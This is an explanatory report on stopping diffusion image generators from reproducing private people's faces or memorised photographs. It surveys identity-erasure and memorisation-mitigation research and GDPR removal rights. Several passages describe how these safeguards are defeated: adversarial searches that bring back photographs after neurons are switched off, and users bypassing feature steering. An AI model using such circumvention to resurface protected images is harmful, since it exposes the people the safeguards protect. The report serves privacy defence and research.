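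Two of the 2026 papers use scores that depend less on fame. Pham and colleagues had a large vision-language model rate how closely each picture resembled the celebrity, from 0 to 4. This might work for a private individual if the tester gave the model photographs for comparison.

Shivam and colleagues compared face embeddings from pictures generated before and after the intervention. The "before" faces came from the model's own output, so the comparison doesn't require a famous face or a real photograph, but the model must generate a consistent face for the name. Across different prompts for the same celebrity, the unmodified model's faces had an average similarity of 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the celebrity, and the researchers warn that the less consistent celebrities are weaker tests of erasure. Most private names are probably weaker tests still. If the model has not learned a person's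 face and generates an arbitrary one, almost any change to the model will produce a different face, and the score will wrongly indicate a successful erasure.

A memorised portrait should be consistent enough for this comparison. But a new face would not prove that the portrait had been erased, since the model might still reproduce the physiotherapist's clinic, uniform and pose. A tester would also need to compare the whole picture with the original, as audits of memorised photographs do.

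### Damage to similar people

Erasing one person from a diffusion model often spoils its pictures of others. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured this on fast generators that make a picture in a few steps instead of 50 or more. Before any erasure, the GIPHY detector recognised other celebrities in 68% of the pictures meant to show them. UCE and three versions of ESD all removed Angelina Jolie from one of these generators, but the figure for other celebrities fell to 26% after UCE and to 20%, 2% and 0.4% after the three versions of ESD. ESD was not designed for few-step generators, which may explain part of the damage.

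Patel and colleagues' own method, CePU, starts with pictures of Jolie drawn by the generator. It edits each picture to replace her while keeping the layout, then trains the generator to favour the edited picture over the original. Earlier methods of this kind compare errors in the estimated noise, which works poorly for few-step generators because they are trained to produce the finished picture almost directly. CePU instead compares the generator's predictions of the finished picture at two neighbouring noise levels. Training makes these predictions agree better for the edited picture and worse for the original.

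On the same generator, CePU removed Jolie completely and left other celebrities recognisable in 55% of their pictures. On an older version of the generator, 19% of the pictures still showed Jolie.

Pham and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by erasing a name in realistic contexts. They trained on prompts such as "Henry Cavill waving", paired with an anchor in the same context, instead of on the name alone. They erased ten celebrities at once and checked 15 others. Adding contexts to ESD lowered the average resemblance score for the erased celebrities from 11.8% to 5.5% and raised the score for the others from 31.7% to 46.2%. With UCE, it lowered both scores, from 4.5% to 2.8% for the erased celebrities and from 31.4% to 24.4% for the others. So the contexts did not always protect other people, although Pham and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

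Like the celebrity detector, their procedure for choosing contexts depends on fame, because it keeps only prompts that produce pictures a recognition model reliably identifies as the target.

For a private individual, the damage might mainly affect people who share their first name, surname or both. None of these experiments tested this.

Erased identities can sometimes be recovered with reworded prompts or deliberate attacks on the model.

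### Feature steering

Shivam and colleagues designed their method, Counterfactual Feature Steering, to avoid harming similar people. It corrects the text encoder's internal vectors while the model generates a picture and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so strictly speaking it is a safeguard added to a service rather than an erasure.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each internal vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. The researchers trained it on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. For each target, they compared the features in prompts that named the person with those in all the other prompts. The difference gives a direction $d$, scaled to length 1. During generation, the software applies this correction at each word position:

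$$z' = z - s\,\max\big((z-\mu)\cdot d,\ 0\big)\,d$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, $\mu$ is its average over prompts that don't name the target, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. If the features lean towards the target, the correction removes some or all of that component. Otherwise, the maximum is 0 and nothing changes.

With erasure at full strength, the faces generated for eight erased celebrities had an average similarity of 0.16 to those generated before erasure. The average was 0.76 for similar celebrities, such as Emma Stone when the target was Scarlett Johansson. Spoiled pictures may explain part of the low score for erased celebrities, because the software found no face in 21% of their pictures, compared with 3% for the similar celebrities.

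The correction also responds to some descriptions. The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced a signal 63% as strong as Elon Musk's name did. This depends on the encoder having linked the description with the name, which seems unlikely for a physiotherapist and her clinic.

The method's selectivity is a drawback for the woman in the T-shirt photograph. If "Unisex T-Shirt" doesn't lean towards her name, the software doesn't change the prompt and the photograph can still appear. The researchers intend the method for hosted services and say that users who control the software running the model can bypass it.

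### Starting from a face

Some generators take a person's face as input, so they can draw someone whose name they have never learned. Two methods from 2026 are designed to stop such generators from drawing a chosen person.

The first, from May, is for Arc2Face, a generator that takes a face embedding in place of a name. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted the ESD target by replacing the empty prompt with the face of a stand-in:

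$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t,t,c_a) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t,t,c_f)-\varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t,t,c_a)\big]$$

In this version, $c_f$ represents the face to erase and $c_a$ represents the stand-in's face. A second term in the loss keeps the generator's estimates for other faces unchanged. Training adjusts only 4.3% of the parameters, in the layers that best distinguish one person from another.

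If the stand-in looks too much like the person being erased, the training changes very little, and if the two look too different, the pictures deteriorate. The researchers settled on a similarity of about 0.2. They took each stand-in from the same collection of photographs, so after the erasure a request for one real person produces a face that resembles another real person, who might also object if this happened in a commercial service.

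The researchers tested PIU on 50 celebrities from CelebA-HQ, erasing one person at a time and using roughly two-thirds of about 15 photographs of each. The average similarity between the generated faces and the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while for other people it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. A version of UCE adapted to the same generator lowered the similarity to the erased person only to 0.59. PIU's score of 0.31 is still above the similarity of 0.2 between the erased person and the stand-in.

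The second method, from June, needs only one photograph. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, studied portrait customisation, in which a user supplies a photograph and describes a new scene for the person in it. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, and a diffusion model draws the portrait from the vector and the text. IREU changes only the encoder:

1. Face-swapping software puts somebody else's face into the photograph and leaves the rest as it was.
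2. The original encoder turns both versions into vectors, $z$ and $z_f$. The 40% of entries that differ most between them are treated as information about identity.
3. The software calculates a new vector for the photograph, $\tilde z = z + \alpha\,M\odot(z-z_f)$, where $M$ is 1 for the selected entries and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ is 100. This moves the selected entries a long way from their old values.
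4. Training adjusts the encoder to output $\tilde z$ for this person and its usual vectors for other people.

After the researchers erased one person, the average similarity between the generated portraits and the supplied photograph was 0.01. It was 0.15 for photographs of the same person that weren't used in training, which matters because a stranger may have a different photograph. Other people's portraits had a similarity of 0.55 to their photographs. When 54 people compared portraits made before and after the erasure, they judged them to show the same person in about 7% of their answers. This rose to 12.5% when the researchers erased five people together.

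The changed encoder also worked in PhotoMaker, another portrait generator, without further training. A company with several services built on one encoder could therefore erase someone from all of them at once.

Both tests used photographs of celebrities, but neither method depends on fame, so the methods would probably work about as well for a private individual. The person would have to give the company at least one photograph, and the company would have to repeat or extend the procedure for each new request. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues leave erasing several people in succession to future work.

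### A supplied face and a memorised photograph

PIU and IREU interfere with a generator's ability to draw someone from a supplied face, which the generator can do without memorisation. Neither checks whether the training data contains photographs of the person, or whether the model can output one.

IREU leaves the diffusion model unchanged, so if the model has memorised the physiotherapist's portrait, the portrait is still there after the erasure. A user who uploads her photograph will get a portrait of somebody else, but prompting the same model with only her name will produce the same near-copy as before, because the prompt never passes through the image encoder.

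PIU changes the diffusion model, so it might disturb a memorised photograph by accident. But its training starts from random noise instead of the person's photographs, and the researchers say they are targeting the identity rather than any particular training image. They measured whether the generated faces resembled the person, but not whether the pictures copied a photograph.

Conversely, if a developer removed the memorised portrait, a user could still upload another photograph of the physiotherapist and get new pictures of her. Someone worried about both risks would need two remedies, because removing a single memorised image is a different kind of edit from erasing an identity.

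Name-based erasure is more relevant when the person's name triggers the photograph. ESD might well stop the physiotherapist's name from producing her portrait, since it trains the model away from whatever it draws for that name, but other captions could still produce it. None of the six papers from 2024 and 2026 discussed here tests erasure in its main experiments on memorised photographs of people who aren't famous, so erasure is unproven for them even when the name is the trigger.

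The shop photographs that Yarkoni and colleagues traced would make a good test of identity erasure. Researchers could erase one of the people from the model, run the product prompt again with many seeds, and compare the results with the original picture. For most of these people, the erasure would have to start from the face, because nobody has found their names.

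## Removing or suppressing a memorised photograph

A developer can stop a model from copying a photograph without knowing who is in it. Remedies that act on the photograph therefore suit private individuals better than name blocks or identity erasure, which require a name or a face. Some of these photograph-based remedies also protect people whose photographs nobody has looked for. Developers can clean the training data, change how they train the model, check requests and pictures during generation, or alter the finished model.

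### Removing duplicates

The most obvious remedy is to keep only one copy of each picture in the training data. If deduplication software finds all 300 copies of the physiotherapist's portrait, the model will train on it no more often than on anyone else's.

Deleting entries with the same web address and caption misses copies stored on different sites, so Nasr and colleagues recommend comparing the pictures themselves. The CLIP embeddings used in their audit make each comparison about 1,500 times smaller, but 160 million pictures still make about 13 quadrillion pairs.

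In "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 thumbnails in CIFAR-10, which reduced the number of pictures that the model copied by 23%. They expect a larger fall for models like Stable Diffusion, where the link between duplication and copying was much stronger.

A few missed copies could still matter. In another experiment, Nasr and colleagues added pictures of random noise to the training data and measured how much the model had learned about each. Some got the highest possible score with only two copies in the data. But the score is based on the training loss, so it doesn't show that the model would output those pictures.

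Removing duplicates mostly misses shop pictures made from the same template. Changing the design on a T-shirt can easily put two pictures more than 0.1 apart, the distance up to which Nasr and colleagues counted pictures as duplicates. Yarkoni and colleagues found that an existing list of duplicates in LAION left out many variants of the same shop picture. A looser threshold would catch more of them, but it would also delete unrelated portraits that share a plain background. A developer could instead look for pairs of pictures that match almost exactly in most of their tiles, though this would take more computing.

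Removing duplicates also does nothing for a photograph that appears only once, like the three that Imagen reproduced.

### Blurring faces

Developers can also blur faces before training, as CommonPool's download program does by default. According to Hong and colleagues, the dataset's curators measured the face detector's recall at 90.5%, so it misses nearly one face in ten. About a quarter of the areas it marks are not faces.

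Faces in the training images can be blurred without anyone identifying the person. Blurring should work for shop templates too, since the model would learn the blurred face along with the rest of the picture. But the model could still copy a tattoo, a uniform or a hospital bed.

The curators found that blurring faces had little effect on the performance of models that match pictures with text. Blurring is likely to harm image generators more, because a generator trained only on blurred faces will presumably draw blurred faces.

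### Varying captions

Somepalli and colleagues studied the role of captions in a second 2023 paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*. According to the summary in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a caption that the model trains on repeatedly becomes a key that retrieves the picture. Somepalli and colleagues therefore tried disrupting the captions, for example by inserting random words.

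The words have to change during training, because a fixed random label makes copying more likely.

Adding random words is easy and doesn't require anyone to find the photograph. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that it often failed to stop the copying in their tests and sometimes put unwanted things in the picture. It also seems unlikely to help with shop templates unless the developer rewrites the product phrase that their captions share.

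Changing only the pictures may not be enough either. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) presents a method for reducing copying by training on noisy pictures. When the researchers used it on its own to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION, it barely reduced memorisation, because the model still relied on the captions. It worked well when combined with remedies that act on the text.

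### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single picture can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one picture. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of models it might produce,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a very small number that allows for rare failures, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including someone's photograph can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. A method that meets this condition can't reliably memorise any picture that appears only once.

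The usual way to limit how much any one picture influences the model is to change each training step. The software calculates how each picture would alter the model's parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum of the changes.

When Nasr and colleagues tried differentially private training on CIFAR-10, training broke down every time, even with $\varepsilon$ around 50. At that value $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$, so the formal guarantee would have been practically meaningless anyway. Either shrinking the model's training updates or adding noise to them was enough by itself to make training fail. They cite other researchers who had trained diffusion models this way with little loss of quality, but that was in 2023 and on a small scale.

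The guarantee also weakens when a photograph is duplicated. If a portrait appears 300 times, removing all the copies changes the training set by 300 pictures, and the limit becomes $e^{300\varepsilon}$. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. A shop template with thousands of variants has the same problem. Developers would therefore need to remove duplicates first, and differential privacy would mainly protect unique photographs.

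### Detecting memorised prompts during generation

A company can also catch copying while the model is drawing. Wen and colleagues found that the noise estimates with and without the prompt, which guidance already uses, differ unusually much when a prompt leads to a memorised picture. They average the size of the difference over $T$ steps:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\varnothing)\rVert_2$$

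Here $e_p$ is the text encoder's output for the prompt and $e_\varnothing$ is its output for an empty one.

Here is an invented example with one step and only two numbers in each estimate. Suppose the estimate is $(0.2, 0.1)$ with an empty prompt and $(0.5, 0.5)$ with an ordinary prompt. The difference is $(0.3, 0.4)$, so $d = 0.5$. If a memorised prompt gives $(1.4, 1.7)$, the difference is $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $d = 2$. With a threshold of 1, the company would flag only the second prompt. (The paper's text says to flag scores beneath the threshold, but its results show that memorised prompts score higher.)

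Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting memorised prompts on the 500 captions from Webster's list and 2,000 other prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 76% of the memorised prompts from the first step of generating a single picture, which took 0.2 seconds. After ten steps it identified 94%. A version of the grouping method from the 2023 audit identified 52% and took about 40 seconds.

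The test doesn't require the training data or the name of anyone in it. It would probably flag the physiotherapist's name if prompting the model with it reproduced her portrait, even if nobody at the company had heard of her.

Refusing every flagged prompt would be a mistake, though. If one prompt in 10,000 is memorised, then out of a million prompts the test would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 10,000. An alternative is to adjust the text encoder's output until $d$ falls below a target and then generate the image. This takes up to six seconds and some extra memory, and the image may match the prompt slightly less well.

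The same calculation shows which words cause the copying, so the company can ask the user to change them. Guessing the words is less reliable. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from imitating the photograph known as the Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that the model still recreated it.

Developers can also use the signal during training, by skipping any captioned picture for which the difference is too large. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 pictures repeated 200 times each, along with 120,000 others. Skipping reduced copying and kept the generated pictures closer to their prompts than adding random words did. Training took about ten hours instead of nine. Because the method can detect a picture only after the model has begun to memorise it, it depends on a well-chosen threshold.

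### Partial copies and the BE-PRSS test

The signal is weaker when the model copies only part of a photograph, because the rest of the picture varies as usual. Chen and colleagues used the cross-attention layers to find the copied part. At the last step, the marker for the end of the prompt normally receives almost no attention. In copied areas it receives a lot, which the researchers call a "bright ending". They use this attention as a map $m$ and give copied areas more weight:

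$$d_{\text{local}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\varnothing))\odot m\rVert_2}{\bar m}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average value of the map. For partial copies, the map raised the detection rate from 56% to 93% over 50 steps, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With ten steps, the original signal already detected 95%, so the gain was much smaller. The map exists only after the last step, so a company can't use it to stop generating a picture early.

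BE-PRSS combines this map with prompt rewriting. In *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a language model looks for a prompt that means much the same as the user's but is less likely to produce a copy.

In 2026 Yarkoni and colleagues tested BE-PRSS on shop templates. They added "Abstract Art" to each product phrase, generated pictures from three seeds, and labelled each picture by hand. The detector found most of the templates (recall 0.72), but nearly half of the pictures it flagged were not templates (precision 0.52). These figures and its accuracy of 0.595 imply that about 43% of the pictures were templates and that the detector wrongly flagged about half of the others. Labelling every picture "not memorised" would therefore have given an accuracy of 0.57.

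On a real service, far fewer pictures would be templates. If one in 100 were, only about 1.4% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Rewriting the prompts didn't help much either. Yarkoni and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 25 new versions of each of the 43 phrases known to produce templates. Before the rewriting, 28 phrases produced a template from at least one of three seeds, and afterwards 22 did. With so few seeds, some of that drop could be chance. Some rewritten prompts also no longer produced the requested item.

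Yarkoni and colleagues think the method fails because it assumes that memorisation depends on one specific prompt. Any natural rewording of a request for a T-shirt will probably still mention a T-shirt. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes partial memorisation as harder to detect and prevent.

### Switching off neurons

*Finding NeMo* presents a method that, like identity erasure, changes the model itself, so it still applies after the developer releases the model. It looks in the cross-attention layers for neurons, individual units of the network, that respond unusually strongly to a memorised prompt:

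$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's response to the prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to ordinary prompts. The software switches off neurons with $z$ above 5 or below −5. It lowers this limit until different seeds no longer start towards the same picture, then turns back on any neurons that make no difference.

For prompts that reproduced a whole photograph, the median number of neurons left switched off was four, and for 28 prompts one neuron was enough. For template prompts, the median was 21, and about a third needed 50 or more. Switching off as many as 750 neurons didn't noticeably damage other pictures. The model needs no retraining and runs as fast as before.

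The researchers compared this with several remedies applied during generation. The first column of figures shows how similar the output is to the memorised photograph, and the second shows how well the output matches the prompt.

| Remedy | Similarity to photograph | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| One random token added | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Four random tokens added | 0.09 | 0.30 |
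| Ten random tokens added | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Wen and colleagues' prompt adjustment | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Rescaled attention | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Neurons switched off | 0.09 | 0.31 |

These results are for whole photographs. For template prompts, the similarity was only 0.04 before any remedy, so this measure can't show whether a remedy has removed the person in a shop template.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), who include all five of NeMo's researchers, reported a serious weakness in it in *Finding DoRI*. They switched off the relevant neurons, then searched for other inputs that would bring the photographs back, making small changes to the text encoder's output instead of trying different words. This made the model reproduce 99% of the photographs from at least one of ten seeds. With a second method, which removes individual weights, 72% of the photographs still came back. The same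 search almost never worked for photographs that the model hadn't memorised.

They conclude that both methods hide a photograph without removing it, and that memorisation is spread more widely through the network than NeMo's results suggested. For a private individual, the danger is smaller than the 99% figure suggests. The search needs the photograph itself, so a stranger couldn't use it to obtain a picture they don't have, and people can't type the altered inputs as prompts. But the photograph is still in the model, and someone might find another prompt that reproduces it.

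Kowalczuk and colleagues' own method searches repeatedly for inputs that reproduce the photograph and fine-tunes the whole model so that these inputs no longer reproduce it. They report that this removes memorised photographs more reliably, without training a new model. They also found that methods for erasing whole concepts, such as a kind of object, are unsuitable for removing individual photographs.

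Both NeMo and this kind of fine-tuning require somebody to find the memorised photograph first.

### Retraining without the photograph

The surest remedy is to delete the photograph from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, because a model can't memorise a photograph it was never trained on.

Training a large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so few developers would retrain one without a photograph for the sake of one person. Leaving the photograph out of the next model is much cheaper, because the developer would have to train that model anyway.

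The developer must also find every copy of the photograph. If a shop used it as a template for showing different shirts, the copies include every picture of the person in any shirt. There may be thousands of these files, and a search for exact duplicates would miss most of them.

### Comparing outputs with training images

A company can compare each finished picture with the training images and withhold any near-copy, without changing the model. This protects people whom nobody has identified, and it works whatever prompt the user typed.

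To detect copies of training pictures, the company has to keep data to compare outputs with. Storing an embedding of 512 four-byte numbers for each of 160 million pictures takes about 330 gigabytes. Doing the same for all 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B would take about 12 terabytes. Embeddings can find likely matches, but confirming a near-copy by pixel distance also requires the training pictures. Storing 160 million pictures uncompressed at Stable Diffusion's resolution would take about 126 terabytes.

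Chen and colleagues object that searching a collection of this size takes a lot of computation, and that giving the filter access to the training data undermines the privacy it is meant to protect. Embeddings are less revealing than photographs, but anyone who obtained them could check whether a particular photograph was in the training data. If a person asks the company to delete their photograph, the company still has to keep an embedding of it so that the filter can stop an existing model from reproducing the photograph.

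A company could store only the photographs that an audit has shown to be memorised. Embeddings for the 107 pictures from the 2023 audit would take about 0.2 megabytes. This avoids most of the storage and most of the privacy risk, but it does not protect people whose memorised photographs nobody has found.

Shop templates are difficult here too, because most comparisons use the whole picture. Chen and colleagues recognised partial copies better by combining the copy-detection score with pixel distance. The combination scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.940 for the copy-detection score alone. Adding their attention map raised this only to 0.995. Those tests compared each output with a known training picture, which is much easier than searching millions of them.

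### Remedies for three kinds of photograph

Many entries in this table are inferences, because researchers have tested these remedies mainly on heavily duplicated pictures. The last column shows whether someone must find the photograph before the remedy can be applied.

| Remedy | Duplicated portrait | Unique photograph | Shop template | Must somebody find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Helps greatly if the software finds the copies | No effect | Little effect, because the variants differ | No |
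| Blur faces | Hides a detected face | Hides a detected face | Hides a detected face | No |
| Vary captions | Helps somewhat | May help if the caption is distinctive | Little effect while the product phrase remains | No |
| Differential privacy | Weak unless duplicates are removed first | Strong in theory, unproven at scale | Weak | No |
| Skip suspicious pictures in training | Helped in tests | Untested | Untested | No |
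| Check and adjust prompts | Works well in tests | Should work if a prompt reproduces it | Less reliable | No |
| BE-PRSS | Should work | Untested | Reduced 28 phrases to 22 | No |
| Switch off neurons | Blocks most known prompts, but the photograph remains | Probably the same | Unclear | Yes |
| Retrain without it | Works if every copy goes | Works | Works only if every variant goes | Yes |
| Compare outputs with training images | Works | Works | Works only if the comparison ignores the design | No, if the company stores all the images |

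## Handling a private person's request for removal

Suppose a patient finds a photograph of her face in a public dataset and wants it deleted everywhere. As in Lapine's case, her surgeon took it for his own records. The website that stores the picture, the publisher of the dataset, companies that trained models on it and people who downloaded it may all have the picture in some form, and she has to ask each of them separately.

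In the European Union, a private person can rely on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. It applies to "controllers", the people or organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. She can ask a controller to delete data about her if, for example, the controller had no lawful basis for using the data, or if she objects and it has no overriding reason to continue. The controller normally has a month to respond. It can refuse on a few grounds, such as freedom of expression or research that the deletion would seriously impair. If it refuses or doesn't reply, she can complain to a national data protection authority, which can order the deletion.

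Her case is stronger than most because the photograph probably counts as health data. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has "manifestly" made the data public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities, and its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public. A photograph that leaked from a surgeon's practice does not meet that test.

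### The website and the dataset

The person should save the picture, its address and its dataset entry as evidence, then ask the website to delete the picture before contacting anyone else. Since LAION-5B and CommonPool contain only links, deleting the picture from the website keeps it out of later downloads, unless the dataset also links to a copy elsewhere.

If the site's operators want to keep the picture, she can ask them to mark it as closed to automated collection. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's download program skips images marked this way. The program ignores current versions of robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid.

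The dataset's publisher can delete the link and the caption. When someone wanted their medical records removed from LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images". That answer is weak under the GDPR, because a caption and a link to a patient's photograph can also be personal data, and LAION chose to collect and publish them. LAION is based in Germany, and the GDPR covers organisations established in the EU wherever the person in the data lives, so someone in California could also make the request. LAION might invoke the research exception, but removing one entry out of 5.85 billion would hardly impair research. It has already removed links to the children's photographs that Human Rights Watch reported.

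CommonPool's entries also contain a hash, a short code computed from the image file. The publisher could search for the same hash to find identical files at other addresses, though a resized copy would normally have a different hash. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, offers an opt-out tool made by the company Spawning AI. Hong and colleagues object that people can use the tool only if they already know their data are in the dataset, and that they must then search for the data themselves.

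### The model developer

The patient can ask the developer to delete its stored copy of the photograph and to stop the model from reproducing it. Article 17 applies to the stored copy in the ordinary way. Whether she can demand a change to the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data about her.

The EDPB holds that a trained model is not always anonymous, because information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though it no longer looks like the original. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the parameters and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both "insignificant" for any person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available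 technology.

A low average rate of copying is not enough to make a model anonymous, because the test applies to any person. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced copies for only 0.03% of the captions in the 2023 audit, but Ann Graham Lotz's name alone produces her portrait, so it is hard to see how that model could count as anonymous.

The EDPB expects authorities to consider more kinds of attack on a publicly available model than on one that only employees can use. Filters on a model's outputs may reduce the chance of obtaining personal data through queries, but they may do nothing against someone who has the model file. If a developer's tests fail to extract any personal data, that is evidence only about the attacks it tried. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set is never anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate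 it. A hobbyist's DreamBooth model of a friend's face seems to be another.

If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The EDPB considers this true even if the developer broke the law in training it. A developer that used the patient's photograph unlawfully could therefore delete its stored copy and keep using the model, though the patient could still complain about the training.

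### One copy in 10,000 attempts

Suppose that a model prompted with the caption of a person's photograph reproduces the photograph in one of every 10,000 outputs on average. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so it is open to argument whether this rate qualifies.

The rate for a single output doesn't settle it, because people can try many times. Yarkoni and Livni generated 11,400 pictures on one graphics card. With that many attempts, the chance of at least one copy is

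$$1-(1-0.0001)^{11{,}400}\approx 0.68$$

An attacker who knew the caption could probably get the model to generate the photograph with little effort. Recognising it would be much harder, because it would typically appear once or twice among thousands of invented faces, and a stranger would have no way to tell which face was real. Someone who already had the photograph could find the match, but would learn only that the model had been trained on it. The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" partly from *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the risk of identification is insignificant if identifying the person would take a disproportionate effort. The developer could reasonably argue that a stranger's search would take such an effort.

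The argument fails if the picture itself identifies the patient, for example through a label with her name. It is also weak if many people use the prompt, as they might if the caption is just the name of a disease. If users of a popular service typed such a prompt a million times, they would receive her photograph about 100 times, and the EDPB's test includes accidental disclosure. I would call a chance of one in 10,000 insignificant for an obscure caption but not for a common one.

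The developer also has to support its claim with evidence. To show with 95% confidence that one prompt produces a copy less than once in 10,000 outputs, it would need to generate about 30,000 outputs from that prompt and find no copies.

### Getty Images in London and GEMA in Munich

In November 2025, two courts ruling a week apart gave seemingly opposite answers on whether a model contains its training data.

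The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it couldn't show that any of it happened in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, saying it did so because Stability had agreed to block the prompts it complained of. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's main remaining copyright argument, that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the UK. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

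That sentence would give a developer only limited support against the patient, because the two sides were not arguing about whether photographs like the Lotz portrait are inside the model. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed the model stored its pictures. Mills & Reeve note that outputs may be nearly identical to training images even though, on this view, the model doesn't store them.

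CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says the judge allowed an appeal because no UK court had considered the question before. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of nine song lyrics word for word in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court agreed that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in OpenAI's models. It held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court accepted that removing data from a trained model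 is difficult, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

Both are copyright cases, and copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. The patient's surgeon, or whoever inherited his practice, probably owns the copyright in her photograph. Getty's appeal will neither give her a claim of her own nor remove her rights under the GDPR, which don't depend on whether the model stores a copy in the copyright sense. The EDPB considers it enough that someone can obtain information about her from the model, even if inaccurate.

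The Munich court's reasoning is closer to the EDPB's, because both infer what a model contains from what people can extract from it. If the ruling stands, she could cite it by analogy when a model reproduces her photograph. But the case concerned a language model and the lyrics of nine songs. The court also dismissed GEMA's personality rights claims, which concerned altered lyrics wrongly attributed to the original lyricists, not personal data.

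### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would count as personal data only for a holder that could identify the person by means reasonably available to it. A dataset publisher might then argue that an unnamed face is not personal data because the publisher cannot identify the person, though face-search services such as PimEyes make that hard to believe.

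The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that it keeps the present definition of personal data but adds an article on pseudonymised data. The article follows the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws largely on the campaign group noyb, describes the Council's text as narrowing the definition. Both descriptions are defensible, because the definition would stay the same but might cover fewer organisations.

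Another new article would recognise AI development as a possible "legitimate interest", one of the lawful grounds for using personal data. Developers would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, but European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* argues that the law would settle in advance part of what developers now have to prove case by case. The patient could still object to the use of her photograph, but the developer would probably find her objection easier to answer.

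The proposal on sensitive data matters more to her. The Commission's text would let developers process health data that entered a training set despite precautions. They would have to delete any they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs. She might then get only an output filter for a memorised clinical photograph. The Council has added safeguards to this exemption, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. None of this is law yet, and in late October 2026 the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position.

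### Copies that other people have downloaded

By the time of Hong and colleagues' audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Article 17 requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request. A publisher can release a corrected version and announce it, but it may not know who has the old one. A list of the deleted links would direct people to the pictures that someone wanted to hide, so the publisher would do better to publish only the hashes.

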